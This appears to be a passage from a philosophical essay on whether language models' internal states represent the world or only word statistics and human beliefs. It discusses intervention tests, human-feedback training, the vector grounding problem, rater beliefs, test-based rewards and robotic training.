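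Williams identifies two gaps in these experiments. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the right country, but GPT-Neo had only been pre-trained to predict the next word, whether or not the resulting statement was true. They also tested only the match with geography. A change that moves Tokyo's pattern towards Buenos Aires may also make it more like the patterns of words that occur near "Argentina", and the experiments don't separate these two effects.

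The evidence also doesn't show that the model is causally sensitive to the relations between its patterns for different cities. To say which country a city is in, the model needs only the pattern for that city. Even if this pattern represents latitude and longitude, the model could be using it on its own, as a bee uses a single dance, and the relations between the patterns would then represent nothing.

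A better test would be to ask the model for the distance between two cities while changing their positions in its activations. As with the character count and the line width, moving both cities by the same amount, say 20° east, should leave the answer unchanged, while moving only one should change it.

### Separating geography from word statistics

Williams proposes testing the two candidates against each other, which is Shea's evidential test with a rival added. Researchers would adjust the activations in one layer to match a real-world structure more closely, separately adjust them to match the structure of word use more closely, and see which change improved the model's performance more.

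The test can work only where the two structures differ. Paris is the capital of France and probably also the city writers mention most often alongside it, so France can't be used for the test. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, since writers probably mention them more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja.

Suppose that a layer takes the pattern for Australia and adds a vector. The result lies 5 units from the pattern for Canberra and 4 units from the pattern for Sydney. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Moving Canberra's pattern 2 units closer would improve the match with capitals, while moving Sydney's pattern 2 units closer would improve the match with word use. Suppose these changes affect the model's predictions as follows:

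| Change to the layer | Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Canberra moved closer | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sydney moved closer | 0.2 | 0.7 |

For a model that has had only pre-training, success means giving a high probability to the word that actually comes next. Which change helps therefore depends on the texts in which the layer is active. If the layer mostly operates when a text is about to name a capital, the next word might be "Canberra" in 8 texts out of 10 and "Sydney" in the other 2. Without any change, the average probability of the right word would be

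0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42.

If the layer operates whenever a text about Australia is about to name a city, the proportions might be the other way round. The averages would then be:

| Change to the layer | "Canberra" comes next in 8 of 10 texts | "Sydney" comes next in 8 of 10 texts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Closer match to capitals | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Closer match to word use | 0.30 | 0.60 |

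The first result would support the view that the layer uses a correspondence with capitals, and the second that it uses a correspondence with names that appear together in text. The results would have to be similar for Nigeria and other countries of this kind, since a single country might be a special case.

A sceptic could accept the first result and still deny that the model represents capitals, because text contains more detailed regularities than which names occur near each other. For instance, the next word after "the capital of Australia is" is usually "Canberra". Since most writers get capitals right, this regularity matches the real capitals almost perfectly, and researchers could hardly improve the model's match with one without improving its match with the other. Williams emphasises this kind of difficulty in the abstract of the paper's *Mind & Language* version, writing that an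 argument for real-world content has to carefully eliminate more "deflationary" alternatives.

Facts that writers often get wrong would distinguish representing the world from representing what people write about it, because a model that has had only pre-training does best by repeating a common mistake. But repeating the mistake wouldn't show that the model didn't use the truth. Williams imagines a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first find the real capital and then adjust its answer to suit the writer, so a correspondence with the real world would help it predict a false statement. To test for this, researchers would have to look for the true answer in an earlier layer and check whether changing it affected the mistake.

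The case for geography would be stronger if researchers showed that one set of locations helps the model with many kinds of text. A city's location affects its time zone, its climate, the ocean it faces and flight times to it, and each of these topics has its own vocabulary and statistics. If researchers replaced only the location in the model's pattern for Sydney with that of Perth, on Australia's west coast, a model that used geography should place Sydney on the Indian Ocean and give shorter flight times to Africa, but still describe Sydney as having an opera house.

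The sceptic could describe each of these changes as a change in the statistics of certain words, but the full description would be a long list of regularities with only Sydney's location in common. Shea prefers "fly" to a list of three species of fly for much the same reason. By that standard, the model's pattern would represent a place on Earth, even though the model learned about it only from text.

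## Chat models trained on human ratings

Whether "Canberra" or "Sydney" counts as a success depends on the language model's task. If the model has only been pre-trained, its task appears to be predicting text. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are also pre-trained, but their makers then train them further, partly on people's ratings of their answers, which may give them a different task.

### If Poland moved its capital

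Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. At first hardly anyone hears the news, so people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw, and so does a language model trained before the move. "Warsaw" is still right if the model's task is to predict the next word, because it is still the word most likely to come next, but it is now wrong if the task is to say which city is the capital, even though the model hasn't changed.

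Both descriptions fit the model's behaviour. Harding accepts a stipulated task, which is enough to run an experiment, but the representation's content would then depend partly on the experimenter's choice. Williams looks for the task in the model's history, as Shea does with the frog.

Training can give a model task functions in Shea's sense. If a model names the right capital however someone words the question, it produces that outcome robustly. If its weights formed because similar answers scored well in training, training has also stabilised the outcome. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also considers Shea's learning-based functions a promising way to apply theories of content to language models, and asks whether it makes sense to assess content without specifying a task.

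The two stages of training reinforce different things. In pre-training, the model gives some probability p to the word that actually comes next in a text, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −ln p.

Suppose the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "Kraków" 0.02. If the text has "Warsaw", the loss is 0.11. If a well-informed writer wrote "Kraków", the loss is 3.91, and training pushes the model towards "Kraków". But the push would be just as strong if the capital had never moved and the writer had made the story up. Williams concludes that pre-training reinforces probable continuations and favours true statements only to the extent that people write them.

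In human-feedback training, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Their choices train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r. A common method fits the scores so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If three raters in four prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model should score A about 1.1 higher. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely while keeping the language model fairly close to its earlier behaviour.

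Developers may ask raters to judge how helpful, honest and harmless each answer is. Raters can then reject an answer because of what it means, which could not happen in pre-training. Williams therefore thinks a chat model's tasks can include giving true answers. Once the raters heard about Kraków, they would prefer that answer even if most texts still said "Warsaw".

### Two conditions and two arguments

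Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, revised 2025, final version published 2026) argues that such training can give a model internal states that are about things outside language, whether or not anyone interprets them. The title refers to a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols, never to the things they stand for. A language model works with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols, but it seems to have the same problem.

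According to the abstract of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

- it stands in an appropriate causal and informational relation to that thing
- a history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the condition about information is the easier one to meet. People write about a world they have dealt with, so their texts carry information about it. A model gets this information only through people, but most of us learn about enriched uranium only through other people too, and our thoughts are still about it.

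The condition about selection is harder to meet, because a state may carry information that played no part in its selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from any *ultimate* function it performs by doing so, such as describing something accurately. They imagine judges who compare answers only by how much truth and falsehood they contain, to show how an ultimate function could arise. Direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred answers more probable, without a separate reward model. Internal states that helped to produce true answers survive this process because of the information they carried, and so acquire the function of carrying it.

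A model that sometimes invents facts can still meet this condition, just as a frog's detector can misfire. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to subjects where training has emphasised accuracy, though they think ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness may also produce functions that involve the world. For example, instructions for repairing a leaking tap are helpful only if following them would stop the leak.

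The revised paper also argues, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough in limited domains. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. Suppose each of 1,000 situations can be described in the same 500 styles. A network could memorise all 500,000 descriptions, or learn the 1,000 situations and 500 styles and combine them. The second method needs much less storage, so training should favour states that track the situations behind the text. The main evidence is the Othello network, whose states for the squares of the board affected its predictions.

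Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a prompt can set up a temporary task of this kind. In an experiment they cite, researchers gave a model a few colour words paired with amounts of red, green and blue, then asked it for the amounts in other colours. The right answers depend on the colours themselves, not only on the words.

The argument from pre-training is strongest for games. In the Othello network's training games, the position on the board directly determined which moves could follow. In ordinary text, the facts affect the words through the writer's beliefs, so a model could efficiently predict what people write about Poland by tracking what they believe about Poland. When the topic is a well-known capital, those beliefs match the facts so closely that efficiency gives no reason to think the model represents one rather than the other. The argument makes it plausible that some of the model's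 states track something that shapes the text, but this could be the world or what writers believe about it.

### Identical models with different histories

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that training on human feedback, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a language model's states are about anything. Pre-training gives the model most of its impressive abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's abilities don't settle whether its states have content, since a simple organism can have states with content and a complicated system can produce impressive results without them. The frog example supports this reply, because the content of the frog's detector doesn't depend on the frog's intelligence.

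In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) imagines a pre-trained model so good that human feedback leaves all its weights unchanged. The model that went through the feedback would be identical to a copy that did not, yet on this view the words of only one of them might refer to things. Developers constantly copy models and keep backups, so Søgaard thinks the view quickly leads to absurd results.

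Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar result in the revised paper. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's. Like Swampman, it has no relevant history, so its states have no content, though even brief training would begin to supply some. They also imagine a model that reaches the same weights as one trained on human feedback, but through pre-training alone. It would have whatever content pre-training can provide, without the content that comes from human feedback.

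Backups are less of a problem than Søgaard suggests. A copy made after the feedback has its weights partly because of that feedback, so it shares the original's history. A copy made beforehand is still awkward, because anyone who grounds content in history has to accept that its content differs from its twin's, just as Shea accepts a difference between the swamp macaque's first reach and its later ones.

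### What the raters believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues that language models have trouble meeting the condition about selection. It holds that a pre-trained model's states represent which words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings, not towards the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly stresses that truths reach a model only through the people who supply its text and feedback, who can easily distort them.

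Ruyant reaches a related conclusion in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, but asks a different question, which is what a whole language model represents in the way that a scientific model represents a planet or an economy. Ruyant answers that it represents a class of appropriate text that the model's makers have constructed.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, explains in more detail why ratings might not connect a model to the world. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article responds to the revised paper of 2025.) A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, so whether flies are present affects which frogs survive. A rater, by contrast, judges an answer by comparing the text with her own beliefs. Cojocariu accepts that this is real selection and that the rater's beliefs are connected to the world, but holds that the model's connection is only derived from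 hers.

We can test this with Shea's distinction between mediated and unmediated explanations. Suppose raters judge answers to 100 questions. They believe the truth about 90 of them and share a mistaken belief about each of the other 10. The table shows how many answers they would approve if a model's states perfectly matched either the facts or the raters' initial beliefs.

| What the model's states match | Raters judge from memory | Raters check the facts first |
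|---|---|---|
| The facts | 90 | 100 |
| The raters' initial beliefs | 100 | 90 |

When raters judge from memory, an answer's truth makes no difference once we know whether they believe it:

P(approval | believed and true) = P(approval | believed and false).

The facts then explain approval only because they correlate with what the raters believe. The explanation is therefore mediated, which makes the raters' beliefs the better candidate for the content. Similarly, Shea's child who claps to make a parent smile has to learn what pleases the parent.

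But suppose a rater doesn't know gallium's melting point and melts some to find out. Until then, she has no belief about it for the model to match. The model's states can correlate with the belief she will form only by correlating with the actual melting point, so here the fact is the better candidate for what they represent. If she looked up the answer instead, the beliefs of whoever wrote it would take the place of hers.

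The judges in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example rank answers only by whether they are true. Real judges have to rely on what they believe is true, so the example assumes the point in dispute unless the judges check the answers. Using several raters helps if they make different mistakes, but no number of raters will correct a mistake they all share. If three raters are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be right 89.6 per cent of the time.

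A defender of content about the world could reply that a representation isn't always about the intermediate step that leads to survival or learning. Flies help a frog survive only through the nutrients in its stomach, yet the frog's fly detector doesn't represent what is in its stomach. Similarly, a child learns to clap through reward signals in the brain, but the function of clapping is to make the parent smile, not to produce those signals. If raters are part of a model's learning mechanism, as reward signals are part of a child's, then their mistakes are faults in that mechanism, and the model's function could still be to give true answers.

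The comparison is weak because a model's answers can change what raters believe. If a false answer persuades them, training reinforces whatever made it persuasive. This makes the raters more like the parent than like the child's reward signals, and their approval is the outcome that training stabilises. The objection that chat models represent human beliefs therefore seems right when raters rely on memory, but it is much less convincing when they check the answers.

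In another argument, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because going outside without protection would kill them. The model will keep recommending stepping outside for some fresh air until it trains on text the settlers wrote. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world rather than the world itself.

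This shows that the model doesn't follow changes in its surroundings, but a state can have content without following such changes. The admiralty chart was still about the Coral Sea even though it didn't change when the *Southern Surveyor* found open ocean. Cojocariu also believes that reference has to begin with an organism's own experience, as when a child gets to know cats before learning the word. That requirement would exclude language models however carefully the raters checked their answers, but Shea's theory doesn't include it.

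Even if giving true answers is one of a chat model's task functions, it doesn't follow that any particular state represents a fact about the world. Human feedback might only teach the model to sound more cautious, or to rely more on word patterns that usually lead to true answers. Williams would use the same intervention test as for pre-trained models, but score the answers by their truth instead of their probability.

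### Rewards without a rater

Developers also train models on outcomes that a machine can check. They might reward a model when its program passes a set of tests, or when its final answer to a mathematical problem matches a stored one. No person judges each attempt, but human beliefs can still be part of the explanation.

Suppose a model has to write a program that checks whether a given year is a leap year, and the tests use the years 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes all three tests but gets 1900 wrong, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. If whoever wrote the tests had wrongly believed that 1900 was a leap year and added a test for it, training would even have reinforced the mistake.

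The reward depends directly on what the program does when it runs. If the test author expected a program to fail and it passed, the model would still get the reward. Suppose the model had a state that tracked the value a variable would have after three steps of the program. The state's correlation with that value could help explain the model's success without relying on anyone's beliefs about the value. A running program is a process in a computer, not a piece of text, so this state would be a good candidate for having content about something outside language. A state that tracked the rules of the calendar would be a weaker candidate, because those rules affect the reward only through the tests the author chose.

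Stored answers may preserve a person's beliefs. If the stored answer for Poland's capital is "Warsaw", the model will get a reward for "Warsaw" until someone updates the file, even if the capital changes. For a question like 17 × 23, a checking program could calculate the answer instead of relying on a stored one.

Tools fall on both sides of this distinction. A search tool that returns a web page supplies what someone has written. If a model predicts tomorrow's temperature and a thermometer determines the reward, the reading comes between the temperature and the reward, much as a rater's belief would. The thermometer could be faulty, but the model's wording can't affect its reading. There is therefore a stronger case for counting the thermometer as part of the learning mechanism, and its errors as faults, than there is for a rater.

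In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière take a positive view of training that connects perception, action and success. Their examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, which learn from images, language and records of robots' movements. They think some of these models' states survive training because those states help the models choose actions that bring about a particular result in the world.

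A body or a camera isn't enough, however. In SayCan, an earlier system that the revised paper discusses, a language model broke spoken requests into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures did not train the model any further. The robot therefore added nothing to what the model's states were about. CLIP has a similar problem. Its training rewarded it for correctly matching pictures with captions, and it is doubtful that this gave its states any other function.

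Cojocariu argues that adding a camera would not help, because models learn from large batches of data in parallel, whereas an animal meets things one after another, from its own position, and they matter to it. The same reasoning would also exclude training on code.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the blog post, points out that engineers also adjust a simple controller, such as one for temperature, until it guides behaviour successfully. People judge success for both the controller and the chat model, so Kryszak asks whether content needs something other than human judgement. Running code against tests partly provides this. A person still chooses the goal, as the designer of Cummins's car did, but doesn't decide whether each attempt has reached it.

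Tools also make it less clear which system has the content. A chat model with a search tool might find a report of the move to Kraków and answer correctly, even though its weights still favoured "Warsaw". Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content then belongs to the language model, to the model and its tools together, or to a process that spans several uses of a tool. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. Training on search results, for instance, might give the model states that represent which source to consult, but none that represent Poland's capital.

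### Content without understanding

Even if some state in a chat model represents Warsaw as Poland's capital, this would not show that the model understands the word "capital", has a mind or is conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly limit their claim in this way. They compare the model's states to cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges without knowing anything about them. Content may be necessary for understanding and knowledge, but they think it is unlikely to be sufficient.

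People easily confuse these questions. Another comment on the blog post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causal connections wouldn't change this. That may be true, but it doesn't count against a claim only about content.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, at least in the case of understanding, without having states directed at the world. On this view, a chat model that represents only what people believe about Poland may still understand questions about Poland.

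A model's states might also have contents that match no human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that training selects whatever helps with prediction, reward or control, and that this may divide up the world differently than people do. A state that researchers label "capital city" might respond to some other feature that most capitals share, so the label would describe the researchers' concept better than the model's.
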